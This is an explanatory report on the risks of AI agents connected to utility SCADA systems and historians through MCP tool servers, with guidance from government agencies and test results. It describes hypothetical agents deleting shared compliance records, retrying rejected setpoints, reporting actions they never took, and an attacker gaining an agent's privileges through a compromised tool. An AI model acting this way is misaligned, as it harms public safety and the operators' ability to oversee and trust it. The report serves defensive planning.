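# AI agents with access to SCADA systems and data historians: risks and safeguards for utilities

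## How utilities control their plant, and what an AI agent adds

Electricity and water utilities run their pumps, valves and breakers through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Operators watch and command equipment at many sites through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A data historian is a database that stores the time-stamped measurements, often for years. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, here usually a language model, to choose and carry out actions through other programs. An agent connected to SCADA or the historian can read the state of the plant and, in some set-ups, change it.

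It is hard to tell how far utilities have adopted AI agents. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee reports that operators are moving AI out of supporting roles and into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms. Lee heads Dragos, which sells OT security monitoring, and he gives no counts. Andy Bochman, a resilience strategist at the consultancy West Yost who earlier worked at Idaho National Laboratory, writes in *AI Guardrails #4* (2026) that he had heard of interest in the water sector in using agents as operations assistants, but he names no utility that runs one.

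In a hypothetical example, a town's water tank has a floor area of 300 m² and a depth of 6 m, so it holds 1,800 m³ when full. The town draws 300 m³ an hour, and a single pump delivers 450 m³ an hour. The level falls by 300/300 = 1.0 m an hour with the pump off and rises by (450 − 300)/300 = 0.5 m an hour with it on, so each hour of lost pumping takes two hours to recover. The lowest 2 m, or 600 m³, are a reserve for fighting fires. With the pump off, a full tank reaches that reserve after four hours and is empty after six.

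### One reading up, one command down

A sensor at the base of the tank converts the water depth into an electrical signal and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that directly runs the pump. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes this arrangement as a control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller works out a response from that measurement and a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a motor or valve changes the process. The tank's PLC might have setpoints of 3 m to start the pump and 5 m to stop it. Without intervention, it would keep the pump off for two hours, run it for four, and repeat.

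The control centre may be many kilometres away. Its server polls the PLC for fresh values at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) over radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite. At 60 seconds, the tank's level moves by less than 2 cm between polls, so the delay hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal for a fault on a power line. The server files the reading under a tag (a named data point), shows it on the operator's screen, and raises an alarm if it is outside its limits. The historian, usually on the same local network, keeps a copy. The reading then goes from the historian to the office network, where engineers plan maintenance and managers read reports.

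Each step up the chain copies data from the step below, so it is further removed from the water itself. Someone who opens the historian sees what the sensor reported at the last poll, under whatever name and unit the tag carries. The bottom of the chain is also the least protected part. NIST warns that many field devices and their protocols have no authentication, so someone could replay, alter or invent data there. A false level would look the same as a true one on the screen and in the historian.

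Commands travel the other way. An operator who wants the tank fuller before a hot afternoon types a new start level of 4 m. The control server sends this setpoint to the PLC. The level is below 4 m, so the PLC starts the pump, and the next few polls show the pump running and the level rising. The operator has changed only one number, and the PLC's fixed logic controls the pump. Much of the power over a plant is therefore permission to change a few setpoints like this one.

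### Levels, buffers and independent protection

Engineers usually picture these systems as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, describe the levels and the kinds of AI they see or expect at each one in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the tank example | AI uses in the agencies' account |
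|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Level sensor, pump motor | A source of data for models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | The pump's PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot local anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | Control server and screen | Predictive models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians | The stored record of levels | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
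| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Maintenance plans, reports | Agents and language models for business processes, analysis of OT data |

In this account, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data the utility has exported from the OT network. An agent with a SCADA connection does not fit this pattern, because its model may run in the office network or a vendor's cloud while its actions take effect at level 2 or 1.

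The industrial demilitarised zone (DMZ) is a buffer network between the plant's levels and the office, and all traffic between the two should pass through it. NIST advises firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a SCADA server or a PLC. A common arrangement puts a copy of the historian in the DMZ for the office to read. A stricter one uses a unidirectional gateway, which lets data flow in only one direction. These barriers stop unapproved traffic, but once a utility has approved a route for an agent, the firewall will let the agent's traffic through.

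Some plants have an additional layer of protection, the safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Designers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would not disable the other, though NIST notes that some modern versions do communicate with the control system. These systems are typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, while a water tank is more likely to rely on an overflow pipe and a float switch. Both kinds of protection work regardless of who sent the bad command, so they guard against a mistaken agent as well as an attacker. But they act only on hazards that an engineer identified beforehand. An overflow pipe, for example, does not stop a tank from using up the water it holds in reserve for fires.

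### Why safety and availability come first

Office IT manages information, so the people who secure it worry first about disclosure and tampering. Logic that runs in OT acts directly on the physical world, moving water and electric current, so NIST ranks safety first there, followed by integrity and availability, and then confidentiality. A stranger learning that the tank stands at 3.7 m would do little harm, but if the PLC fails with the pump off and the level at 3 m, the town is drawing on its fire reserve an hour later.

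The same ranking explains habits that can look lax to an IT department. A utility has to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so it can't simply reboot a misbehaving server as an office can. OT equipment lasts ten to fifteen years or longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, so much of it predates current security features. Each software update waits until both the vendor and the utility have tested it. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. *Principles of operational technology cyber security* (2024), published by cybersecurity agencies, lists "Safety is paramount" as its first principle.

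One result is that OT equipment tends to accept whatever reaches it without checking it. Many of these systems were designed for safety and reliability, not cyber security (ASD's ACSC, 2026). NIST adds that older components may lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and that operators in some plants share logins. For decades the main defence was to keep outsiders off the network, which does little to protect against a program that the utility itself has given access.

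Confidentiality still matters. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams remain useful to attackers for years. Even a read-only agent can therefore do damage if it sends this material to the wrong place.

### From fixed logic to agents

Utilities automated their plant long before language models existed. The oldest digital form of this automation is ladder logic, which programs programmable logic controllers (PLCs) as chains of conditions, such as starting a pump if the level is below 3 m and stopping it if the level is above 5 m. An engineer can read every line and test every branch, and the same inputs always produce the same output.

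Predictive models came later. They learn from past data to make predictions, for example to forecast the next day's demand or flag a pump whose vibration resembles that of pumps that later failed. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional case in which a model must warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, and they name the risk that staff replace equipment too early. Such a model can be wrong, and it can drift, or lose accuracy as the plant or its data diverge from the training data. But its output is a number or a warning, and a person or fixed logic usually decides what happens next.

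On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce text. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, which are operations it can call in other programs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. According to the agencies, agents are distinctive because they pursue goals that nobody has fully specified, without continuous human intervention.

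An agent works in a loop. It reads data, decides on a next step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it judges the task complete. Suppose that at 20:00 an operator asks an agent to refill the tank on cheap night power, which starts at 22:00, and to keep the fire reserve intact. The agent reads the level tag (4.5 m) and the pump's status (off). It queries the historian and calculates that demand is 300 m³ an hour. At that rate the level will be 2.5 m at 22:00, half a metre above the reserve. The PLC would normally start the pump at 3 m, on expensive power, so the agent calls a tool that holds the pump off, then reads the status to confirm that the command worked. At 22:00 it releases the pump and checks that the level is rising.

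The operator supplied only a goal, and the agent assembled that sequence of steps from the tools and data it had. Barath Raghavan and the security writer Bruce Schneier compare this cycle to the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots (*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier on Security, 2025). They warn that agents have to base their decisions on observations they cannot trust.

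Engineers have a more basic objection, which is that generative AI's answers vary. For that reason, the International Society of Automation, a professional body that writes standards for industrial control, rules it out for autonomous control of high-consequence systems. *AI Guardrails #3* (Bochman, 2026) quotes the society's briefing with approval. The objection seems right but incomplete. Turning the randomness down would make an agent give the same answer to identical inputs, but a working plant hardly ever produces identical inputs twice. Engineers also can't step through a language model branch by branch, as they can with a ladder program. The society does allow for generative AI where a human makes the final decision.

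### Harm without a break-in

OT security developed around the threat of an outside intruder. Someone outside the utility has to get into the office network, cross the DMZ, obtain a login that the control system accepts, and then learn which tag drives which pump. This takes time. Lee reports that one group, which Dragos calls KAMACITE, spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Every stage also gives defenders something to notice, such as a login at an odd hour or a connection between two machines that have never communicated before. Unusual activity stands out on OT networks because their traffic is more repetitive and predictable than office traffic.

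An authorised agent, one to which the utility has knowingly given valid credentials and permissions, goes through none of these stages. In the earlier example, in which the agent held the pump off for the evening, a rise in demand to 450 m³ an hour shortly after 20:00 would make the level fall by 1.5 m an hour instead of 1.0. At 22:00 the level would stand at 1.5 m, and 150 m³, a quarter of the fire reserve, would be gone. The pump would come on as planned but could only match demand, so the level would not recover until the town used less water. The security logs would show an approved account sending a well-formed command along an approved route.

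Bochman argues in *AI Guardrails #1* (2026) that cybersecurity was about keeping bad actors out of systems that otherwise worked as designed, whereas generative AI brings in systems that can "cause harm while working exactly as instructed, through authorized access", in normal operating conditions. He says authorised systems can drift, make things up, degrade, or optimise towards results nobody wanted, and that traditional cybersecurity monitoring does not register any of this as an anomaly. He calls this "intrinsic risk" in *AI Guardrails #5* (2026).

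Bochman bases the claim on how the tools work and illustrates it with scenarios rather than incidents or tests. It holds best if "cybersecurity monitoring" is taken literally, so that it excludes process alarms. A low-level alarm at 2 m would have sounded in the control room at about 21:40 regardless of who had stopped the pump, because it responds only to the water level. Problems are harder to detect when every reading stays within its limits while the plant's condition worsens.

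People already cause harm through authorised access. Operators make mistakes with valid credentials, and NIST counts unintentional human error among the threats to OT. Utilities have had a long time to build defences against such errors, including training, limits on setpoints, alarms and a colleague at the next desk. But ASD's ACSC and its partners write that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always translate to autonomous agents. The tank example suggests one reason. The agent had only its tags and its instructions, while an operator on shift that evening might well have known about the heatwave or the burst main behind the extra demand.

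An attacker may also work through an authorised agent. In the six agencies' example, a malicious actor compromises a minor tool that an office agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker's actions then run under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. Someone reading those logs would have trouble telling whether the agent had been manipulated or had made a mistake.

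Bochman heard Schneier speak at a summit on AI and cybersecurity that the SANS Institute, a training organisation, held on 20 and 21 April 2026. By Bochman's account, Schneier called integrity the number one security problem in AI, described it as closely related to correctness, and said that without it the lines between safety, reliability and cybersecurity start to blur. Bochman adds that in OT those lines have always blurred. Suppose the agent works from a level of 4.5 m when the true level is 3.5 m, because the sensor has stuck, an attacker has altered the value, or the model has misread the tag. In all three cases the pump stays off and the level reaches the reserve an hour early, and at that moment nobody can tell whether the maintenance crew, the security team or the vendor should deal with it.

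### The joint guidance of December 2025

Bochman also writes that water utilities are working under frameworks that do not cover AI that fails or drifts. He may be nearly right about binding rules for water, but governments had by then published advice on the subject. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced the joint guidance on AI in OT on 3 December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, several security vendors and some Australian infrastructure operators contributed.

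The guidance has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers should build it securely.
- Consider AI use in the OT domain, starting with whether there is a business case and whether an established technology would do the job.
- Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks, with testing before and after deployment.
- Embed safety and security practices into AI and AI-enabled OT systems, which covers human oversight, monitoring and ways to fall back on conventional control.

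All of the guidance is voluntary. Its disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligations. Mandatory standards such as NERC CIP, which covers the North American bulk electric system, are separate. The agencies list model drift, fabricated output and the loss of operators' manual skills among the risks, so official advice includes much of what Bochman calls "intrinsic risk".

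The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and a model can produce a plausible but false answer that an operator then acts on. The agencies are more permissive about other decisions, advising utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They also advise pushing data out of the OT network rather than giving an AI system standing access into it.

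Much then depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing the equipment from physically harming people and property. Holding a pump off for two hours to save on electricity is a commercial choice on most evenings, but on the evening when demand rose, it determined how much water the fire service could draw. The six agencies that wrote about agents in May 2026 were stricter and advised organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. However, that document addresses agents in IT environments, and the one on OT places agents among the business systems at levels 4 and 5. A utility that wants an agent to write setpoints will therefore have to work out for itself which of its routine adjustments are safety decisions.

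## How agents get access to SCADA and historian data

A utility has to know what an agent can reach, whichever adjustments it allows the agent to make. The connection the utility approved may be only one of several. A supplier can add another in a software update, and an engineer can create one by installing an AI assistant on a laptop.

### Listing the routes

An inventory of AI access works better if it starts from the plant systems rather than the AI products, because the products change every few months. The utility lists the interfaces, accounts and machines that can reach each historian, SCADA server, engineering workstation and backup, then checks what AI software could use each of them.

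Historians offered interfaces to other programs long before AI agents existed. The PI System is a historian sold by AVEVA, an industrial software company. *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure* (Afshari, 2026) shows it with a web interface and a server for OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. An engineer with a valid login can write a short program that lets a language model use either one as a tool.

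A tool server gives agents access to such interfaces through a list of operations they may call. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. Some tool servers connect to a historian and others to the SCADA system itself. Ignition, a SCADA platform from Inductive Automation, has a central server called the gateway, which holds the tags, runs scripts and exchanges values with the PLCs. A tool server that logs in to the gateway can reach every site the gateway serves, subject to the login's permissions.

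Vendors also add agent connections to products that a utility may have approved years earlier. PTC's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) announced a public preview of MCP in version 10.1 of ThingWorx, an industrial data platform, so that agents can read industrial data and "perform actions across systems". A utility taking inventory of agent access should therefore check the release notes of software it already uses. It should also include business partners, since Afshari's roadmap shows utilities and manufacturers sharing live data with equipment vendors and analytics companies, any of which could run an agent on that data.

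The utility can request the list of tools directly from each tool server it finds. It should use the agent's own credentials, because under the tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), the list may depend on the caller's permissions. One inventory at installation is not enough, because the list may also change over time. The NSA warns that a server's capabilities can often change after the user has approved it, without new approval.

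### One tool call, from question to value

Suppose an operator types "What is the level in the town tank?" into a chat application. The steps below follow *ignition-mcp*, WhiskeyHouse's open-source tool server for Ignition, and the gateway code in its *WebDev Endpoint Setup Guide*. WhiskeyHouse has since replaced this version, but it shows each step plainly.

1. The chat application has already requested the tool server's list of tools. It gives the model each tool's name, description and expected inputs, along with the operator's question.
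2. The model selects the tool `read_tags` and fills in the tag's path, for example `Town/Tank1/Level`. If it does not know the path, it can call `browse_tags` first.
3. The application sends this call to the tool server.
4. The tool server turns the call into a web request to the gateway and logs in with its own username or API key.
5. A short script on the gateway looks up the tag and returns its path, its value (4.5), a quality code that indicates whether the reading is good, and a timestamp.
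6. The result travels back to the model, which writes "The tank is at 4.5 m."

Requests reach the gateway under the tool server's account, so the gateway's log does not show which operator made a request, or whether a person made it at all. The gateway script can also omit useful information. The sample script for a competing server, Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server*, returns the value and quality code but not the timestamp. A model using it would have only the quality code as a sign that a reading was hours old.

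The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to let a model find and call tools by itself. Its designers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the software works without this safeguard. A March 2026 post on the protocol's blog suggests that an application might automatically approve a tool if a trusted server labels it read-only (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The label is the server developer's description of the tool and does not itself prevent the tool from writing data.

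### The same server can write

In the WhiskeyHouse guide, the gateway uses the same web address for reading and writing live tags. The script reads tags if the request contains a list called `paths`, and writes a value if it contains a `tagPath` and a `value`. A firewall that allows traffic to this address therefore allows both, unless it also inspects the contents of each request. The July 2026 version of MCP makes filtering somewhat easier because each call now carries the tool's name in a header (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A filter in front of the tool server could block `write_tag` by name, but requests sent straight to the gateway would bypass it.

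Another address in the guide runs any Python script that the agent sends. The script can use Ignition's functions, including those that write tags, so one call can do what would otherwise take hundreds. WhiskeyHouse warns users to deploy this feature with extreme care. The sample code records each attempt in the gateway's log but stores only a 12-character fingerprint of the script, so an investigator could see that a script ran but not what it contained.

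Open-source MCP servers for Ignition differ in what they disable. WhiskeyHouse's *Ignition MCP Server* gives agents every operation of a separate command-line program. The package directory Socket describes another server, written by the developer jsgorana, on its *ignition-mcp* page.

| Server | Tools | Writing to live tags | Running scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiskeyHouse, earlier (*ignition-mcp*) | 37 | On as soon as the user sets up live reading | Off by default, with its own switch |
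| WhiskeyHouse, current | 92, plus combined workflows | Offered; destructive operations need a `confirm` value | Offered; destructive operations need a `confirm` value |
| Nodeblue | 17 | Off by default | Off by default, but the switch for writing turns it on too |
| jsgorana (Socket) | 43 | Off by default; needs a switch and a `confirm` value | No general script tool in its list |

These switches provide less protection than they appear to. In jsgorana's server, the assistant sets `confirm` after the user approves, so the server cannot verify the approval. The setup instructions also call for an API key with read and write access to the gateway. Switching off writing blocks changes through the tool server, but another program with the key could still make them. An optional list restricts which tags the tool server may write.

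The developers do not present all of these tools as ready for a working plant. WhiskeyHouse labels its current server "Local development only" and notes that it does not authenticate the programs that connect to it. Nodeblue describes live writes in its free server as "unaudited" and sells a product with human approval and audit records. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to change or delete.

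Limiting the values an agent can set helps, but the agent may try another value after a rejection. The MCP specification advises applications to return errors such as "value out of range" to the model so that it can correct the input and retry. If the server rejects a stop level of 6.5 m because the tank is only 6 m deep, the agent may try 5.9 m next.

### What is on offer, and what is in use

Some of these connections are sold as finished products. In July 2025, HighByte, an industrial data company, released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Hub, which includes an MCP server that lets agents use data pipelines as tools. Version 4.3 added ready-made tools for OPC UA and for MQTT, a messaging protocol common among sensors.

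Inductive Automation is at an earlier stage. It previewed an MCP module for Ignition in September 2025 (Inductive Automation, 2025) and later released a free early-access version without support. *MCP Module Early Access* explains that the module comes with no tools, so users write scripts that become tools. The sample configuration uses a wildcard to expose every tool in a project, which the company calls useful for testing. In the same thread, staff give February 2027 as the planned date for the full release. Users there struggled with permissions, and some turned off the requirement for encrypted connections to get theirs working, at least one of them in a test environment. Ignition's sales engineers also showed an AI assistant called Iggy on stage, but a reply in the forum thread *Ignition AI* says that, as far as its writer knows, the company never turned it into a product.

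AVEVA's work on giving AI agents access to its historians is mostly still planned. In May 2026 Afshari presented an MCP server for the PI System, with access to all its data and events, and a companion AI server that would connect to a language model of the customer's choice. The slides include a disclaimer that they do not commit AVEVA to anything. A press release that month introduced AVEVA's MCP integrations with "Looking ahead" (AVEVA, 2026). AVEVA (2026) then scheduled a conference session for 2 September on connecting its other historian, AVEVA Historian, to language models through MCP. The session suggests progress but does not show that the connection has been released.

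Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, an AVEVA customer, built its own MCP server for the PI System, according to AVEVA's conference abstract *Enhancing Maintenance with PI MCP Server and Generative AI*. The server lets agents query tags, time-series data and event records to support maintenance of a gas turbine fleet that the company monitors worldwide. Mitsubishi makes turbines and is not a utility, but its fleet presumably includes machines at customers' power stations. If so, an agent could be reading the data that a power company shares with its turbine manufacturer, even if the power company has never connected an agent itself. The abstract reports no results and does not mention write access.

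There is less evidence about utilities themselves. Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* describes a water platform whose agents are still in development. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, Xylem Vue describes agents as autonomous coordinators and says some critical decisions would require human validation. AVEVA's plans and the documentation for the Ignition servers don't name any electricity or water utility. This is only weak evidence that utilities haven't adopted agents, because a utility running a pilot has little reason to publicize how the pilot connects to its controls.

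The best figures on users come from Inductive Automation's survey of people who downloaded its module. About 75% were controls or automation engineers, and about 80% wanted agents to help with project development, such as writing scripts and building operator screens. Fewer wanted help with data analysis or live troubleshooting. The survey covers Ignition users in general, not utilities specifically, but it suggests that many early users are starting by using agents to work on the software that runs the plant rather than on its data.

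### Assistants on engineers' laptops

An AI assistant that runs on an engineer's laptop and can operate other programs can reach plant systems without a tool server, through any session the engineer has open. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* calls this "Shadow AI access" and illustrates it with two hypothetical cases.

In one example, an engineer asks an assistant to speed up a slow laptop. The assistant deletes large folders that look unused, but they are on a shared drive open through a remote session and contain production records the plant needs for compliance reviews. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update. The assistant recommends removing the update, and the technician does so. This restores the connection but also brings back the security flaw the update had fixed. Neither request was about plant control,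 so a ban on using AI to operate equipment might not have covered either one.

Agents can get similar access through project files. Nodeblue's server can read an exported Ignition project from a laptop's disk without connecting to the gateway. In the forum post *MCP server For Ignition*, a user describes building an operator screen entirely through an assistant, without opening Designer, Ignition's engineering tool. Any review step a utility attached to Designer would not have covered that work.

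AI assistants on engineers' laptops are hard to detect from the plant's systems, because the SCADA server records the engineer's ordinary login. The utility has to inspect the laptops to learn which ones hold project files or can open a session to the plant, what AI software is on them, and whether approved office programs have gained AI features since the last check.

### The access ladder

It helps to rank permissions by how far one mistake can spread.

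| Rung | What the agent does | What a single error can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exported copy | Analyses data that the utility has copied out of OT | A report or forecast, and the plant only if someone acts on it |
| Live reading | Queries SCADA or the historian directly | The same, plus the speed and availability of the system it queries |
| Advice to operators | Recommends actions | Anything the operator can change, if the operator agrees |
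| Work orders | Creates or schedules maintenance jobs | The equipment and crew named in the job |
| Setpoint changes | Writes target values | One control loop and whatever depends on it |
| Control logic changes | Edits PLC programs or gateway scripts | Every later action of that logic, at every site that shares it |

The town tank shows how the upper rungs differ. The pump normally stops at 5 m, so if a mistaken work order takes it out of service, the tank falls to its 2 m fire reserve in at most three hours. But a crew has to arrive first and may notice the mistake. A wrong setpoint takes effect without a crew. Suppose the agent writes a start level of 0.3 m instead of 3.0 m. After the pump stops at 5 m, the level passes the fire reserve in three hours and reaches 0.3 m after 4.7 hours. Refilling to 2 m takes another 3.4 hours. The PLC works as programmed throughout, and the fire reserve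 is short for 5.1 hours of every 14.1-hour cycle until an operator changes the start level to 3.0 m.

Raising the start level does not correct a logic error. If the agent deletes the line that starts the pump, the tank empties five hours after the pump next stops at 5 m, whatever the start level. If the utility copies the program to twenty pumping stations, all twenty have the fault.

Real software does not keep these access levels separate. A single switch in Nodeblue's software takes an agent from reading live data to running scripts on the gateway. Some powers do not fit neatly into any level. In the WhiskeyHouse guide, the address for reading alarms also lets an agent acknowledge them, which signals to the control room that someone has seen them. An agent that edits operator screens changes what everyone in the control room sees. Both powers deserve the same caution as setpoint changes,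 even though neither moves a valve. A laptop assistant starts with its user's access, which for a controls engineer is often the highest level.

### Is read-only access safe?

Read-only access, if enforced, prevents the most direct errors, such as mistyping a setpoint or deleting a line of logic. It gives the most assurance when the agent sees only a copy of the data that leaves the plant by one-way transfer, or when its SCADA account has no write permission. A read-only setting in the tool server gives less assurance, since someone can change it and the account behind it may still have full rights.

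Even when read-only access is properly enforced, an agent can still affect operations through the people who rely on its reports. If an agent reads an old value and reports 4.5 m when the tank is at 3.5 m, an operator may hold the pump off for the evening, just as an agent with write access would, and the log will show this as the operator's decision. An agent's omissions can also affect what people do. In the AVEVA presentation *AI Powered OT DevOps*, Hawkes (2026) proposes that AI could make a first pass at control-room checks and direct the human checker to the items it flags. Hawkes suggests this for small or simple changes and does not think AI can replace the checker. But a fault that the AI fails to flag would then get less human attention than it does now.

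Reading data also puts load on the system. Hawkes gives a hypothetical example in which an agent is asked to analyse "Boiler 2" over the last month. The agent finds 200 boilers, requests a month of history for all of them, times out, and tries again one by one. With one tag per boiler and one stored value a minute, 30 days of history comes to 200 × 43,200, or 8.64 million values. Hawkes warns that this could quickly overwhelm a production historian that operators may be relying on at the time. Having agents query a separate copy would keep the load off the historian that operators use.

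Read-only access can also expose sensitive information. Nodeblue's read-only tools return the source code of scripts, database queries, and the contact details of people who receive alarms. A companion program matches SCADA tags to the PLC logic behind them. For one plant, an agent with these tools could quickly assemble much of the control-loop map that took the intruders in Lee's account months to build. The results go to the model, which may run on a vendor's computers, so sensitive material can leave the utility even when everyone involved is honest. Historian data alone show less than project files do, but someone with years of readings could still work out when pumps run, how fast tanks drain and how operators respond to a fault.

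Finally, utilities often want to store an agent's results, such as a demand forecast, beside the measurements. Inductive Automation documents a function in an older version of Ignition that lets scripts insert data into tag history, and Afshari's roadmap shows a connector that brings data from AVEVA's analytics platform back into the PI System. Writing to a historian can cause harm even though no PLC is involved, because other programs read the historian too. For example, a pump scheduler might take its demand figure from a tag that the agent fills. If the agent stores 300 m³ an hour on an evening when the town draws 450, the scheduler may leave the pump off until 22:00. The town would then lose a quarter of its fire reserve, the same loss as when the agent controlled the pump directly.

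## How an agent can go wrong without an attacker

An agent with valid permissions and an honest user can still leave a town short of water. It may act on a bad reading, misread a good one, report an action it never took, or follow an incomplete instruction. These failures disrupt pumping in different ways and leave different evidence, and some of them were happening long before AI.

### What a flat line can mean

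A historian usually does not keep every measurement. To save space, the program that collects the readings may pass on a new value only if it differs from the last one by more than a set amount, called the deadband, or if a maximum time has passed. Many historians also discard any value that lies close to a straight line between its neighbours. With a deadband of 5 cm, a tank whose level falls at 1.0 m an hour produces a new value every three minutes. If the level falls from 5 m to 3 m over two hours, the second filter can discard nearly all the values between the first and last.

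A program that queries a historian for a water tank's level at a particular minute will often find no stored value. The historian fills the gap by drawing a straight line between the stored values on either side or by repeating the last one, depending on the tag's settings and the query. Both methods work well as long as data keep arriving. But suppose the radio link to the tank fails just as the pump filling it stops at 5 m, and comes back six hours later. In that time the tank falls to 3 m and refills to 5 m. Unless the system has marked the gap, the historian shows a steady 5 m for all six hours. If the pump's status is also recorded as "off" before and after the outage, an agent estimating demand from these records would conclude that the town used no water in those six hours.

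Averages can hide just as much. In the earlier example of a start level mistakenly set to 0.3 m, the tank's level averages 2.65 m over a full cycle, which is above the fire reserve, even though the level is below the reserve for more than a third of the time. An agent that requests averages to avoid overloading the historian could easily miss the shortfall.

A flat line on a level trend may therefore have several causes. The level may be steady, as it would be if the pump were running and the town were drawing 450 m³ an hour, or its movement may be smaller than the deadband. The link may have failed, so that the system is repeating the last value. A technician may have locked the value by hand during maintenance and forgotten to release it, or the sensor may have failed. The timestamp and quality code help with a failed link, but a sensor with a blocked inlet can keep sending a normal signal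 for the wrong depth, which the PLC records each time as a new, good reading.

### The frozen level tag

Suppose the utility lets an agent decide when to start the pump, with instructions to save power by leaving the pump off until the tank level falls to 3 m. At 20:00 the level is 4.5 m, the pump is off, and the level sensor sticks.

| Time | True level | Level tag | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
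| 20:00 | 4.5 m | 4.5 m | Leave the pump off |
| 21:30 | 3.0 m, when the pump should start | 4.5 m | Leave the pump off |
| 22:30 | 2.0 m, the fire reserve | 4.5 m | Leave the pump off |
| 00:30 | Empty | 4.5 m | Leave the pump off |

The tank reaches the reserve after (4.5 − 2.0)/1.0 = 2.5 hours and is empty two hours later. Throughout, the reading is within its limits, the agent's account is allowed to hold the pump off, and doing so would be correct if the tank were at 4.5 m. The low-level alarm at 2 m does not sound because it uses the same tag.

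The agent's effect depends on where the value froze. If the sensor is stuck, the PLC gets the same wrong level and would have left the pump off even without the agent. If the link between the PLC and the control centre has failed, the PLC still has the true level and would normally start the pump at 3 m. The agent makes this case worse because its hold on the pump stays in force and nobody can lift it remotely until the link is back. If only the historian's copy has frozen, only the agent is using the wrong level, while the operator's screen is right and the alarm sounds at 22:30.

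Comparing the level with the pump's status and the demand would expose the fault in all three cases, because the level can't stay constant while the pump is off and the town is drawing water. An agent that looks only at the level tag would miss the fault.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a related incident at a low-humidity air-conditioning test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, where a humidity reading held at 0% triggered a chain of equipment stops. The plant mostly runs below 5% relative humidity, where its sensors are unreliable, so a reading of zero would not have looked implausible.

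### How agents have done in tests

Joo and Kim also let agents change setpoints on this plant, which makes theirs the most realistic of the recent tests. Others have used simulations. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests agents on equipment faults in a simulated chemical plant. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, an agent that repairs simulated power networks, and *GridMind* (2025) describes one that analyses them. In the earlier *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language models controlled two small laboratory heaters.

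| Test | Plant and task | Models or agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kim | Real air-conditioning plant: bring humidity or temperature into a target band | GLM-5.2, gpt-5.6-sol | Reached the band in 12 of 14 runs |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026 | Simulated chemical plant: keep it running through 20 fault scenarios | GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 18 plant stops with no agent, 7 to 13 with an agent acting unchecked, 5 to 15 with various checks on its actions |
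| *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* | Simulated power networks: remove violations of operating limits | GridDebugAgent | Fully repaired 17 of 39 cases |
| *GridMind* | Simulated power networks: find the best generator settings within the network's limits | Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet | All succeeded on a network of 118 connection points |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025 | Two heaters and a simulated copy: hold a temperature while a fan cools one heater | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Llama models | Larger average error than a conventional controller for every model |

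The Korean plant has commercial equipment, a PLC and the usual imperfect sensors, and several research groups use it daily. But the agent could change only one setpoint in each run, and nobody introduced any faults. The chamber temperature also took about three hours to respond to a change, which is closer to the pace of a water tank than that of a power grid. The two failed runs are weak evidence about the agents' skill, because both started with the chamber warmer than usual after daytime experiments.

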